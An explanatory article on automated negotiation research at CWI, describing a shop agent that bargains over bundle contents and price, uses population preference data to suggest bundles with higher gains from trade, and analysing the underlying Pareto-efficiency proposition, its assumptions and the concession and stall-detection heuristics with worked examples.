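# Bargaining agents that use aggregate preference data to find deals better for both sides

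## Bargaining over several issues at once

Automated negotiation uses software to reach agreements by exchanging offers. Between 2003 and 2010, researchers at the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, developed a method for a shop that bargains with a single customer over both what she buys and what she pays. When the talks slow down, the shop proposes a different purchase that should suit both of them better. It chooses this purchase partly by using what it knows about its customers in general.

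In *Automated Negotiation and Bundling of Information Goods*, Somefun, Gerding and colleagues (2004) describe their first shop, a news seller with no price list. A customer picks the categories she wants, such as religion, culture and politics, and chooses full articles or only headlines for each. She pays a fixed price for the whole selection, plus a smaller price for each full article she opens in a category where she ordered headlines. The contract runs for a short period, typically a day. Bargaining is useful here because the value of political news varies with the reader and the morning's events, while a standing price list would have to suit every reader on every day.

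### The setting

A bilateral negotiation is one between two parties, and an issue is anything their agreement has to settle. In a simple version of the news shop, each category is an issue with two possible values, in or out, and the price is another issue. The categories the customer gets form the bundle, and a bundle with a price is a deal.

The parties take turns making offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed the standard form of this procedure, in which one player proposes how to divide a pie and the other either accepts or refuses and continues bargaining. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011) specify that a party can use its turn to accept the last offer, make a counter-offer or quit. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes alternating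 offers over several issues as the usual model for a person bargaining with a software agent.

In the CWI shop, the customer and the shop bargain under slightly different rules. In *Negotiating over Bundles and Prices Using Aggregate Knowledge* (Somefun, Klos and La Poutré, 2004), the customer names a bundle and a price in her opening offer. After that she names only prices, and only the shop can change the bundle. If she dislikes a new bundle, she shows it by bidding low. Restricting her to prices keeps the model simple, and Somefun and colleagues expected no difficulty in letting customers propose bundles too.

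The customer's valuation of a bundle is the most she would pay for it, and the shop's is the least it would accept. Both sides have a reason to keep their valuations private. If the customer revealed hers, for example, the shop could charge her that much. She therefore opens below her valuation, the shop opens above its own, and both then move closer by making concessions.

A buyer and a seller can fail to reach a deal even when one would benefit both. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, examined more than 25 million exchanges on eBay, where a buyer and a seller alternate offers on price and each can make up to three. About 45% ended in agreement. In many of the others, no price would have suited both sides, because the buyer valued the item less than the seller did. Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*,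 estimated that for the median product in their eBay data, talks broke down in 37% of the cases where the buyer valued the item more than the seller did and a sale would have benefited both.

Nobody can observe those valuations directly, so Freyberger and Larsen inferred from the pattern of offers how often a sale was worthwhile. In the working version of the study (Freyberger and Larsen, 2023), buyers and sellers of one popular phone agreed in 26.6% of negotiations, while the buyer was inferred to value the phone more than the seller did in at least 46.5%. At most 57% of the worthwhile sales (26.6/46.5) therefore took place, and at least 43% were lost.

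Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. As Backus and colleagues note, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both valuations are private and neither side can be sure a worthwhile deal exists, any procedure for trading between the two will miss some deals that would have benefited both. (An outside subsidy could get round the theorem, but shops and their customers do not usually have one.)

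The CWI researchers gave every round a fixed chance of ending the talks, rather than modelling impatience or deadlines in detail. Slow bargaining therefore risks losing the customer, even though the model has no separate penalty for time. Somefun and colleagues set the chance at 1% per round in their first experiments, which adds up to 18% over twenty rounds. They used 2% in a later paper, which raises the figure to 33%.

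### Price alone, and price with contents

Suppose the customer would pay at most €5 for a bundle of politics and culture news, and the shop would accept no less than €4. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The customer's net value is her valuation (€5) minus the price, and the shop's is the price minus its valuation (€4), so the two always add up to €1. Economists call this total the gains from trade. As long as the bundle stays the same, haggling can only change how the customer and the shop divide that €1.

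If the shop adds sport, the customer would pay up to €8 for the three categories, and the shop would accept as little as €5. At a price of €6.50, each side gains €1.50, which is more than either could have gained from the smaller bundle at any price the other would accept. Agreement is also easier to reach, because the range of prices acceptable to both sides is now €3 wide instead of €1.

Removing an item from the bundle can work just as well. If culture costs the shop €2 to supply and the customer values it at only €1, the shop can drop it and cut the price by €1.50, leaving both 50 cents better off. A change that helps at least one party and harms neither is a Pareto improvement. Changing the bundle can produce a Pareto improvement when changing the price alone cannot, and the bundle to look for is the one with the largest gains from trade.

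The same thing happens in negotiations outside shopping. Fatima and colleagues describe two parties negotiating over two issues, where each party cares more about a different issue. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, both come out ahead, but they can only make this trade if they discuss the issues together. Fatima and colleagues compared three procedures for parties with deadlines: settling all the issues as one package, separately but in parallel, or one after another. Only the package procedure always led to a Pareto-optimal deal, though it can take more computation than the others.

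Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *PieArena*, which tests language models as negotiators. They compare haggling over a single price to splitting a fixed pie, whereas parties negotiating several terms can enlarge the pie while they compete for shares of it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) similarly notes that studies of bargaining by language models often use a buyer and a seller with one price between them. Such a test can't be used to assess whether negotiators can find a trade across issues, but this can be tested with a job contract that covers salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date.

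### Why the good bundle is hard to find

A shop with ten goods can offer 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different non-empty bundles. Each additional good roughly doubles the number, and twenty goods make more than a million. These are too many to try one by one. If the shop proposed a new bundle every round, with a 1% chance each time that the negotiation would break off, half of its customers would be gone after 69 rounds, with more than 900 bundles still untried.

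The shop could do better if it knew what the customer wanted, but it knows only its own costs. The customer knows what sport is worth to her but not what it costs the shop, so she cannot tell which of the things she would like are cheap for the shop to provide. Both could share their preferences with a mediator, who would work out the best bundle for them. Somefun and colleagues considered this option in their paper on the news shop, but pointed out that both parties would have to trust the mediator with their preferences and often pay for the service.

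Klos, Somefun and La Poutré (2009), in *Automated Interactive Sales Processes*, observe that customers often have what they call limited active knowledge. A customer can judge an offer when she sees it, but she cannot come up with all the interesting combinations herself because she does not know what is available. In their example, a car buyer arrives with a model and a price in mind, and the salesperson brings up light metal rims, a stereo, financing, insurance or a trade-in of the old car. The salesperson often prefers adding an item at a reduced price to discounting the car itself. Most of the useful suggestions have to come from the salesperson, who knows the stock and the margins.

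Even trained people with clear instructions miss some of the possible joint gain. At the end of a negotiation course, Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer with several terms. On average, the pairs reached 87% of the largest possible joint gain. The exercise was easier than a real purchase in one respect, because each student had a written role with defined payoffs. A customer deciding whether she wants the culture pages has to work out her own payoffs as she goes.

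### Combining the crowd with the customer

The CWI method uses aggregate preference data, meaning knowledge of how valuations are distributed and correlated across a whole population of customers, to choose which bundle to suggest. If people who pay well for politics also tend to value economics, then a customer who has just made a decent offer for politics is a good prospect for a bundle with economics added. The method uses her own offers to decide when to suggest it. If she raises her price by only a few cents a round, she is unlikely to reach the shop's minimum before the talks break off, so the shop proposes the new bundle. If she bids well for it, the shop keeps looking among bundles close to it. If she bids poorly, the shop suggests something else, even though the population data favored that bundle.

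In the original news shop, which Somefun and colleagues presented at a 2003 workshop on electronic commerce, the customer chose the categories and the shop could vary only the fixed price and the price per article. The shop made minor use of past sales data, to estimate how many articles an average customer would open. It looked for Pareto improvements only in the mix of the two prices. Suppose a customer expects to open two articles and the shop expects her to open ten. If the shop lowers the fixed price by 50 cents and raises the price per article by 10 cents, she expects to save 30 cents and the shop expects to earn 50 cents more. Both expect to gain only because their forecasts differ, and if hers is right, the shop loses 30 cents. Adding a category that she values above its cost can benefit both sides even when their forecasts agree.

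In 2004, Somefun, Klos and La Poutré made the contents of the bundle part of the search and used population data to guide what to suggest. In a follow-up paper, *Online Learning of Aggregate Knowledge about Non-linear Preferences Applied to Negotiating Prices*, they noted that finding a better bundle, price aside, is a form of recommendation, which to their knowledge nobody had made part of a negotiation before.

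Recommender systems suggest further products to online shoppers based on what a shopper has selected and what other people bought with it. They suit customers who do not know the catalogue. Klos and colleagues object that two customers who select the same first item get the same suggestions however much their tastes differ, and that the price rarely adapts to the combination. This is too harsh on a recommender with a long purchase history for each customer, but fair to one with no such history. The CWI shop has no history for individual customers because it stores past negotiations without identities.

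Negotiation research dealt with individual counterparts and with price, but it generally assumed that both parties already knew everything on offer, and agents that learned about preferences usually learned only from their current counterpart. Klos and colleagues combined negotiation with recommendation. Their shop suggests a bundle at a price, and the customer replies with a price of her own. The shop learns very little when a customer ignores an ordinary recommendation, but it can compare a counter-offer with her last bid. She has a reason to provide this information, without filling in a form, because bidding can get her a better deal. Since she is bargaining, her bid may be well below what the bundle is worth to her, so the shop gives more weight to how her bids change from one bundle to the next than to their level.

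## Gains from trade and Pareto dominance

Before suggesting a different bundle, the shop needs to tell which bundles could be better for both sides. Somefun and colleagues use a simple test that compares bundles by their gains from trade and ignores the price. They prove that this test picks out exactly the bundles on which an efficient deal is possible. The proof relies on assumptions that some real customers do not meet.

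### Why the price cancels out

Write V(b) for the customer's valuation of a bundle b, S(b) for the shop's valuation, and p for the price. Adding the two net values gives

(V(b) − p) + (p − S(b)) = V(b) − S(b).

Every euro the customer pays is a euro the shop receives, so the price cancels out and the gains from trade, G(b) = V(b) − S(b), depend only on the bundle b.

Suppose a shop sells subscriptions to internet, phone, television and live sport, and one customer values three of the possible bundles as follows.

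| Bundle | Customer's valuation | Shop's valuation | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| b: internet and phone | €100 | €70 | €30 |
| b′: internet, phone and television | €130 | €80 | €50 |
| Sports bundle: b′ plus live sport | €150 | €135 | €15 |

The two sides are close to agreeing on b at €85, which would give each €15. The shop then proposes b′. The shop gains more than €15 if the price is above €95, and the customer gains more than €15 if the price is below €115. Any price between €95 and €115 therefore makes both better off than b at €85 would. At €105, each side gains €25.

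This range is €20 wide, which is the difference between the gains from b′ (€50) and the gains from b (€30). In general, if the old price is p, the shop breaks even on the switch at p + S(b′) − S(b), and the customer breaks even at p + V(b′) − V(b). The difference between these two prices is G(b′) − G(b). Changing p shifts the range without changing its width, so the shop can compare the two bundles without knowing what price the haggling over b would have reached.

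The shop also doesn't need to know the customer's full valuation of either bundle. Adding television costs the shop €10, so it is worthwhile if the customer values television at more than €10. She values it at €30, but the shop would have made the same recommendation if it had guessed €20 or €50.

### The proposition and its proof

According to Somefun and colleagues' proposition, every deal on a bundle with the highest gains from trade is Pareto-efficient, and no deal on any other bundle is.

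Any deal on a bundle b\* with the highest gains is efficient. Suppose some other deal were a Pareto improvement on it. One party's net value would be higher and the other's would be at least as high, so the two would add up to more than G(b\*). But the net values from any deal add up to the gains from its bundle, and no bundle has gains above G(b\*), so no such improvement exists.

To prove that no other deal is efficient, take a deal on a bundle b at price p, where b has lower gains than b\*. The shop can offer b\* instead at the price

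p\* = p + S(b\*) − S(b).

The customer pays the old price plus whatever the new bundle adds to the shop's minimum. The shop's net value stays the same, since p\* − S(b\*) = p − S(b). The total rises from G(b) to G(b\*), so the customer receives the whole increase. She is better off and the shop is no worse off, so the deal on b was not efficient.

In the subscription example, p\* is €85 + €10 = €95. The shop still gains €15, while the customer gains €35 instead of €15. If the shop charges slightly more than €95, both gain from the switch.

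The proof doesn't depend on how the value of a bundle relates to the values of the goods in it. Robu, Somefun and La Poutré (2005), in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*, could therefore use the same measure for goods whose worth depends on what else the buyer gets. Their example has four items, each costing the seller $2. The buyer values items 2, 3 and 4 together at $13, and they cost $6, so the gains are $7. Robu and colleagues name this as the bundle with the highest gains, but by their figures all four items together also yield $7, since they are worth $15 to the buyer and cost $8. By the proposition, deals on either bundle are efficient, so switching between the two can't help one side without hurting the other.

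One side may still refuse an efficient deal. At €200, b′ is efficient because any change that helped the customer would hurt the shop, but the customer would refuse it because she would lose €70. The proposition compares deals only with each other, not with buying nothing. If a bundle has negative gains from trade, no price can make both sides prefer it to no deal.

In their follow-up paper, Somefun and colleagues simulated a shop with ten goods. On average, the best bundle for a customer gave the two sides combined gains of 1,203, and the worst gave −1,024. Each customer opened with a bundle that differed from her best one by three randomly chosen goods. These opening bundles had average gains of 439, nearly two thirds less than the best bundles.

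### Domination depends on the price

In both papers, Somefun and colleagues write that the bundle with the highest expected gains "Pareto dominates all other bundles". This is too loose, because whether a bundle makes anyone better off depends on its price. Although b′ at €120 is an efficient deal and b at €85 is not, switching from b to b′ at these prices is not a Pareto improvement. The switch raises the shop's net value from €15 to €40, but the customer's gain falls from €15 to €10.

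The proof supports the narrower claim that, for every deal on a bundle with lower gains, there is a price at which the best bundle is a Pareto improvement. Somefun and colleagues choose such a price in their proof, so the mistake is in the summary, not the mathematics.

The switch from b at €85 to b′ at €120 does pass a weaker test, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. *Weakening Transferable Utility* (Demuynck and Potoms, 2018) discusses this criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose, whether or not they do. The shop gains €25 and the customer loses €5, so a refund between €5 and €25 would leave both better off. A switch to a bundle with higher gains from trade always passes this test. To make the switch a Pareto improvement as well, the shop has to lower the price of b′ enough to compensate the customer.

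The shop can't calculate the right range exactly because it doesn't know the customer's valuations. In the first simulations, it applied the same percentage mark-up to the new bundle as to the old one, apart from the concession it made every round. At €85, the mark-up on b is about 21%. The same mark-up on b′ gives a price of about €97, which is within the range.

This rule works less well when the shop removes something. If it drops an item that costs it €10, its profit at a 21% mark-up falls by about €2. The shop is slightly worse off even if the item was worthless to the customer, so a better bundle at the usual mark-up is not always a Pareto improvement.

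### Popular bundles and efficient bundles

The customer values the sports bundle more than the other two, but it has the lowest gains from trade. Live sport adds €20 to her valuation and €55 to the shop's costs. With b at €85, she and the shop would each gain €15. To gain as much from the sports bundle, she could pay no more than €135 and the shop would need at least €150, so no price would match b for both.

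The shop would suggest the sports bundle if it recommended whatever the customer valued most, and b if it recommended whatever was cheapest to supply. It needs both valuations to find b′. This is a weakness of recommending products only because similar customers like them, since those customers' enthusiasm is evidence about V(b) but not about S(b).

The shop could lead the customer to b′ without a recommendation by charging its minimum plus the same fixed amount for every bundle. With a fixed amount of €15, the prices would be €85, €95 and €150, and the customer's net values would be €15, €35 and €0, so she would choose b′. But the price list would reveal how the shop's costs differ between bundles, and the shop would earn the same €15 from every customer, including those willing to pay much more. With ten goods, the customer would also have to read 1,023 prices.

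Somefun and colleagues designed their first simulation to separate popular bundles from efficient ones. Bundles that customers valued highly for their size were also relatively expensive, so the shop could not succeed just by suggesting what people liked. In the follow-up, the shop gave a discount for combining goods, but only on bundles of up to three. They added this limit to avoid what they called the trivial problem of customers wanting to buy everything.

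That trivial case is realistic for some digital goods. If another copy of an article costs a news shop nothing, and selling it does not displace other sales, then S(b) is zero for every bundle. The gains from trade then equal the customer's valuation, and the most popular bundle is also the efficient one. If she values every category at least a little, the shop should offer her all of them. The CWI method is more useful where costs vary, for example because the shop pays licence fees for some of its content.

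### What the result assumes

The first assumption is that both sides can put a monetary value on a bundle, and that this value does not depend on the price they agree on. Somefun and colleagues do not require satisfaction to rise in proportion to net value, as long as more net value is always better. For example, a customer can care less about her fiftieth euro of gain than about her first, because this does not change which of two deals she prefers.

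The effect of the assumption is visible on a graph with the customer's net value on the horizontal axis and the shop's on the vertical axis. The deals on b lie on a straight line where the two values add up to €30, and those on b′ lie on a parallel line further out, where they add up to €50. Changing the price only moves the parties along a line, so they have to change the bundle to reach a different line. Since parallel lines never cross, the bundle on the outermost line is the best choice however the parties divide the gains.

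Economists call this property transferable utility: one party can transfer some of its benefit to the other without any being lost. Demuynck and Potoms explain that without it, the lines may become curves that cross. One bundle can then be better when the customer gets most of the gains and another when the shop does, so no single bundle is always best.

Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, work out exactly when the property holds for a couple who share some purchases and make others individually. Once the shared purchases are fixed, each person's satisfaction, measured on a suitable scale, must rise in a straight line with the money left for individual spending. The slope may depend on what they share, but it must be the same for both people. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the assumption's main drawback is that it limits how much people can differ.

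For a bargaining shop, the assumption can fail when the bundle changes how much money matters to the customer. Someone who has committed most of her monthly income to a car may care more about the next €100 than she did before, while the dealer cares about it as much as ever. A day's news costs too little to have this effect, so the assumption is safer for the CWI researchers' original news shop than for the car sales they later used to illustrate their method.

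The second assumption is that each customer makes at most one purchase per period. Suppose a customer who takes b today would come back tomorrow for another deal with gains of €30, but b′ would satisfy her for both days. Her two purchases would then produce €60 in total, compared with €50 from b′. The shop would have to compare sequences of purchases, because the single bundle with the highest gains could be the wrong one to recommend.

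The third assumption is that the price can take any value. If the shop could charge only €85 or €120, it could not improve on b at €85. At €85, b′ would bring the shop only €5, and at €120 it would leave the customer with only €10. Rounding to whole euros does much less harm, because a suitable price always exists if the better bundle's gains are at least €1 larger.

Somefun and colleagues also formally allow negative prices, but the result does not depend on them. As long as the shop never sells below its minimum, the new price in the proof is at least the shop's minimum for the new bundle. Negotiations without payments are harder, because no price can compensate the side that loses from a change.

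### A customer with a limited budget

The result can fail when the customer has a spending limit, even if valuations are in money and the shop can set any price. Suppose the customer has only €90. She can still buy b at €85, which gives each side €15. To do as well selling b′, the shop would need at least €95, which she does not have. She is even further from being able to afford the sports bundle. No affordable change helps one side without hurting the other, so b at €85 is now Pareto-efficient, although its gains are €20 lower than those of b′.

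The customer's €90 limit does not make every deal on b efficient. If b sold for €75, the shop would gain €5 and the customer €25. Both would do better with b′ at €88, which she can afford and which would give the shop €8 and her €42. Deals on b are efficient only at prices above €80, because the shop then earns more than the €10 it could make by selling her b′ for €90, the most she can pay.

Only half of the proposition therefore holds when the customer has a budget. Any affordable deal on the bundle with the highest gains is still efficient, because the argument about totals does not depend on how much money she has. But a deal on another bundle can also be efficient, because she may be unable to pay the price that would make switching worthwhile. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2016) reports that maximising total value is likewise sufficient but not necessary for efficiency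 in auctions where bidders want the greatest value rather than the greatest value minus price.

*Competitive and Revenue-Optimal Pricing with Budgets* (Finster, Goldberg and Lock, 2023) gives an example with two buyers and one unit of a divisible good. For illustration, suppose the first buyer values the whole unit at €10 and has €3 to spend, while the second values it at €8 and has €2. The market clears at €5 per unit, so the first buyer gets 60% of the good and the second gets 40%. The total value is €9.20, compared with €10 if the first buyer had the whole unit. The outcome is still Pareto-efficient, because the first buyer has no money left to buy the second buyer's share.

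Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, distinguish what a buyer would pay with unlimited money (willingness to pay) from what the buyer has (ability to pay). They confirm that when budgets are very large, the efficient outcomes are exactly those with the highest total value. For tighter budgets, they propose counting each buyer's value only up to the buyer's budget. They do not recommend this for hospital beds, where they write that favouring people who can pay more would be morally repugnant.

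In the subscription example, this cap reduces all three of the customer's valuations to €90. The capped gains are €20 for b, €10 for b′ and −€45 for the sports bundle, so b ranks first. A shop that learns from bids is likely to see figures close to these, since the customer can't bid more than she has. When she refuses to go above €90 for b′, the shop can't tell whether she has little interest in television or little money.

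If she isn't interested, the shop should look for another bundle, but if she is short of cash, it could let her pay €90 now and €10 later, assuming that she will have the money by then and that the delay costs the shop nothing. At a total price of €100, b′ is again better for both sides than b at €85.

### The price that efficiency leaves open

Without a budget limit, the proposition identifies b′ as the best of the three bundles but gives no reason to prefer one price over another. At €96, the customer gains €34 and the shop €16, and at €114 these gains are reversed. Both deals are efficient and improve on b at €85, but this does not show that either split is fair.

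Within this range, the shop would gain most from a price near €115 and the customer from one near €95. Neither knows the other's valuation, so they still have to haggle over the price.

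## Concession heuristics and the signs of a stalled negotiation

Each side follows a concession tactic, a rule that sets how far its offer moves in each round. Somefun and colleagues gave their simulated bargainers simple tactics that require no knowledge of the other side's valuation. The shop tracks how fast a customer's bids rise and is more likely to propose a different bundle when they rise slowly.

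### Two ways to concede

With a time-dependent tactic, a customer opens some way below her valuation and closes the gap round by round, whatever the shop does. Somefun and colleagues express the gap as a fraction of her valuation:

gap(t) = gap(0) · exp(−δt)

Here t is the number of rounds since her opening bid, and δ sets how fast she concedes. If she values a bundle at V, she bids V × (1 − gap(t)). The shop lowers its price in the same way, asking S × (1 + gap(t)) for a bundle it values at S.

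In the subscription example, the customer values the internet and phone bundle at €100 and the shop values it at €70. If her opening gap is one half, she starts at €50. With δ = 0.1, her next bids are €54.76, €59.06 and €62.96. With δ = 0.03, they are €51.48, €52.91 and €54.30. Each round she closes the same percentage of the remaining gap (about 10% or 3%), so her steps shrink and she never quite reaches €100.

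In the first experiments, customers had opening gaps of up to one half and values of δ between 0.1 and 0.4. For the follow-up, Somefun and colleagues fixed the opening gap at one half and δ at 0.03 for both sides. The smaller δ made the bargaining much slower. A gap takes 7 rounds to halve when δ is 0.1, and 23 rounds when it is 0.03.

A tit-for-tat customer bases her concessions on the shop's offers rather than on how much time has passed. When the shop's new offer is better for her than its last one, she gives up part or all of the improvement in her next bid. If the shop cuts its price from €105 to €101.67, for example, a customer who matches concessions in full raises her bid by €3.33.

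She measures the improvement in net value, so a better bundle counts as much as a lower price. A good change to the bundle can bring a much larger concession than a price cut. Suppose the shop had instead added television, which raises her valuation to €130, and asked €116.19. Her net value from the shop's offer would have risen from −€5 to €13.81, an improvement of €18.81. After bidding €50 for the smaller bundle, she would now bid €98.81 for the larger one, well above its €80 cost to the shop.

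If the shop's new offer is worse for the customer, she does not take back an earlier concession in response. Somefun and colleagues added this restriction to make the bidding less chaotic.

### Tougher and softer tactics

Both tactics belong to a larger set that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings developed for software that handled a business process at British Telecom (*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, 1998). Agents representing different departments negotiated over the work needed to quote a customer for a new network. The agents' tactics depended on the time left before a deadline, on another resource such as the number of alternative suppliers, or on the other side's behaviour.

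An earlier paper on the same system, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* (Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, 1997), gives a formula for conceding towards a deadline T. A buyer who opens at the bottom of her range has, by round t, moved this fraction of the way to the top:

(t/T)^(1/β)

Suppose her range runs from €50 to €100 and she has 20 rounds. With β = 1 she concedes steadily and offers €75 in round 10. With β = 0.2 she offers only €51.56 in that round and makes most of her concessions just before the deadline. Negotiation researchers call this tough approach Boulware. With β = 5 she already offers €93.53 in round 10, which makes her a conceder. The CWI tactic is closer to a conceder's, since its largest steps come first, but it has no deadline.

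Faratin and colleagues tested such tactics in simulated haggling over a single price. When there was plenty of time, Boulware agents got good prices but closed far fewer deals, and agents that conceded steadily earned more on average. The researchers had expected the Boulware agents to do best in these conditions. When deadlines were short, even the conceders did better than the Boulware agents.

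Buyers also did better than sellers in these simulations, partly because some agents matched concessions in percentages. If a buyer raises her bid from €50 to €55, a seller asking €105 who copies the proportional change comes down to €95.45, giving up €9.55 in return for €5. The CWI customers avoid this bias by matching concessions in money.

A tit-for-tat agent also needs an opponent whose concessions it can imitate. Sierra and colleagues point out that two tit-for-tat agents may negotiate forever if they have no time limit. In the experiments, the CWI shop always used the time-dependent tactic, so a tit-for-tat customer had price cuts to respond to.

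### Deciding when to propose another bundle

Slow bargaining can be a sign that a bundle offers the two sides little to share. Suppose both use the time-dependent tactic with an opening gap of one half and the same δ. Their offers meet when V × (1 − gap) = S × (1 + gap), so the gap at that point is

(V − S) / (V + S).

The larger the gains from trade are relative to the two valuations, the less each side has to concede before they agree. For the three subscription bundles, this gives the following results.

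| Bundle | Gains from trade | Price where offers meet | Rounds with δ = 0.1 | Rounds with δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and phone | €30 | €82 | 10 | 35 |
| Internet, phone and television | €50 | €99 | 7 | 25 |
| The same plus live sport | €15 | €142 | 23 | 75 |

Adding television to the negotiation brings agreement sooner and raises both sides' net values, even though neither side changes its tactic. If talks have a 2% chance of breaking off each round and δ = 0.03, about half of the negotiations over internet and phone would last long enough to reach a deal, compared with 60% if television were included from the start.

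The shop cannot calculate these times because it doesn't know V. It estimates them from the customer's last two bids for the same bundle:

rounds still needed = (shop's valuation − current bid) / (current bid − previous bid)

It then makes a random choice between lowering its price on the current bundle and proposing another one:

chance of a proposal = 1 − exp(−0.25 × rounds still needed)

The chance rises with the estimate because longer talks are more likely to break off.

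For the customer who opens at €50 and has δ = 0.1, the second bid is €54.76. She is €15.24 short of the shop's €70 and has just moved by €4.76, so the estimate is 3.2 rounds and the chance of a proposal is 55%. With δ = 0.03, she is €18.52 short and has moved by only €1.48, so the estimate rises to 12.5 rounds and the chance to 96%.

The formula printed in the first paper subtracts the previous bid, instead of the current one, from the shop's valuation. This always adds one round to the estimate and would raise the chances in the example to 65% and 97%. The follow-up and the 2009 version use the current bid.

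Somefun and colleagues do not derive the figure of 0.25, which makes the shop quick to propose another bundle. If 12.5 more rounds were really needed, a 2% risk of losing the customer in each round would mean losing 22% of such customers, yet the shop proposes another bundle 96% of the time. Because the shop makes a new random choice after every bid, even the faster customer has an 89% chance of receiving at least one such proposal before her bids pass €70.

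This haste does little harm in the simulations with time-dependent customers, because their gap shrinks with each round, whichever bundle the shop offers. If the shop tries a bad bundle and then returns to the old one, the customer's bid for the old bundle is as high as it would have been had the shop never switched. A real customer might lose patience or feel that the haggling had started over.

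### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the next steps will be as large as the last one, but a time-dependent customer's steps keep shrinking. With δ = 0.03, the shop would estimate after her second bid that her bids will pass €70 by about round 14, but they pass it in round 18.

Reaching €70 doesn't end the negotiation either, because the shop is still asking for more. Klos and colleagues describe the estimate as the point where the customer's projected bids meet the shop's planned concessions. That would be a better measure, and in this example it gives about 24 more rounds. But their printed formula uses only the shop's valuation and gives 12.5. The actual number of remaining rounds is about 34.

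Once her bid is above €70, the printed formula gives a negative number of rounds and a negative probability. If the shop treats that probability as zero, it stops looking for other bundles just when a sale has become profitable. In the slow example, the two would then haggle over the internet and phone bundle from round 18 to round 35, with a 29% risk of breaking off, even though a bundle with television would still be better for both.

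The rule also cannot distinguish a patient customer from one who places a low value on the bundle. A second customer might value internet and phone at only €65, open at €50 and concede quickly, with δ = 0.38. Her second bid would be €54.76, the same as that of the customer who values the bundle at €100 and has δ = 0.1. The shop would estimate 3.2 rounds for both, but the first customer would eventually pay about €82 and the second would never pay the shop's minimum. Both customers fit the ranges that Somefun and colleagues used in their first experiments. In the follow-up, every time-dependent customer had the same δ and opened at half her valuation, so slowly rising bids always meant a low valuation relative to the shop's cost.

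A third bid would help the shop tell the two customers apart. The first customer's next bid is €59.06, which lowers the estimate to 2.5 rounds, and the second's is €58.01, which raises it to 3.7. If the shop knew that both followed the exponential formula exactly, it could calculate their valuations from three bids, but the calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If the first customer rounded her bids to €50, €55 and €59, her valuation would appear to be €75 instead of €100.

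Such a calculation is more reliable when it uses more bids. In a later version of the method, Klos and colleagues have the shop fit a curve to a series of bids for one bundle and check whether the curve predicts the customer's later bids. They use this to learn about valuations, but it could also improve the estimate of how long the negotiation will take. But the shop has to hold back its proposals while it collects the bids.

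A Boulware customer causes the opposite error. The buyer with β = 0.2 has 20 rounds to move from €50 to €100. In round 10 she raises her bid by 64 cents to €51.56. At that rate, the shop would estimate that she needs 29 more rounds to reach €70, but she passes it seven rounds later. The shop could wait if it knew about her deadline, but it can't tell from two nearly identical bids whether she is holding out or has reached her limit.

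If her bid does not rise, the formula divides by zero. This is best read as a complete stall, so the shop should make a proposal. If her bid falls, the formula again gives a negative number, and the shop would keep offering the same bundle when it has most reason to change it. The simulated customers never lower their bids, but a real one might, for example after finding a cheaper offer elsewhere. A practical version of the rule would need to treat a flat or falling bid as a separate case.

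### Keeping the price and the bundle apart

In each round, the shop first decides whether to accept the customer's bid. If it refuses, it uses the stall rule to decide whether to change the bundle. If so, a separate procedure uses population data to choose the new one. The concession tactic sets the price. Each part can be replaced without rewriting the others, so a shop could adopt a tougher tactic or get better population data without changing anything else.

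The gains from trade do not depend on the price, so the shop can look for a better bundle without knowing the final price. Choosing a bundle and agreeing on a price are harder to separate if the customer has a spending limit.

The CWI group had already used a similar division for the two prices in their news shop. *Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré, 2006) describes the general version. A concession strategy sets how much an offer should be worth to the agent making it. A search method then looks through the offers worth that amount for one that the other side will like better. The agent can therefore bargain hard over its own share without wasting joint gains.

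*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how much the method of choosing offers can matter when the concessions stay the same. Two versions of an agent lowered their targets on the same schedule in a three-issue negotiation. One picked at random among the packages that met the target, while the other conceded first on the issue it valued least. The second version's offers were all Pareto-efficient.

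Other designs differ in when they concede and when they search. In *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators* (Faratin, Sierra and colleagues, 1999), an agent can concede quickly or search more slowly for a trade between issues. It can search when it has plenty of time, and may switch to conceding when a deadline approaches or the other side is reluctant to concede. The CWI shop concedes throughout and searches when the customer is reluctant. This suits a shop that can look up a promising bundle with little computation and has no fixed deadline.

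The shop can't fully separate a customer's preferences from her pace of concession, because a low bid for a new bundle may mean either that she dislikes it or that she is conceding slowly. Comparing successive bids reduces this problem, since the gap between her bid and what the bundle is worth to her changes little between rounds. With δ = 0.03 and an opening gap of one half, her bid for an unchanged €100 bundle rises by less than €1.50 from one round to the next. When the shop adds television, her bid rises by more than €15, mostly because she values the new bundle more.

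## Using population data to choose the alternative

Once the shop decides to propose another bundle, it has to guess which one offers the largest gains from trade with this customer. Her latest offer is one clue, because the current bundle must be worth at least that much to her. Somefun and colleagues combine this clue with the population data.

### What one offer reveals about another bundle

Suppose the customer has offered p for bundle b. For each alternative b′, the shop wants to know

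E[V(b′) | V(b) ≥ p] − S(b′)

E stands for the expected value, or average, and the vertical bar means "given that". The shop takes all customers who would pay at least p for b, works out what they would pay for b′ on average, and subtracts its own valuation of b′. The result is the expected gains from trade, and the best candidate is the bundle with the highest expected gains.

To calculate the average, the shop multiplies each possible valuation by its probability and adds up the results. The formula printed in the first paper leaves out the multiplication, so it would always give 1. Somefun and colleagues print the correct version in their follow-up.

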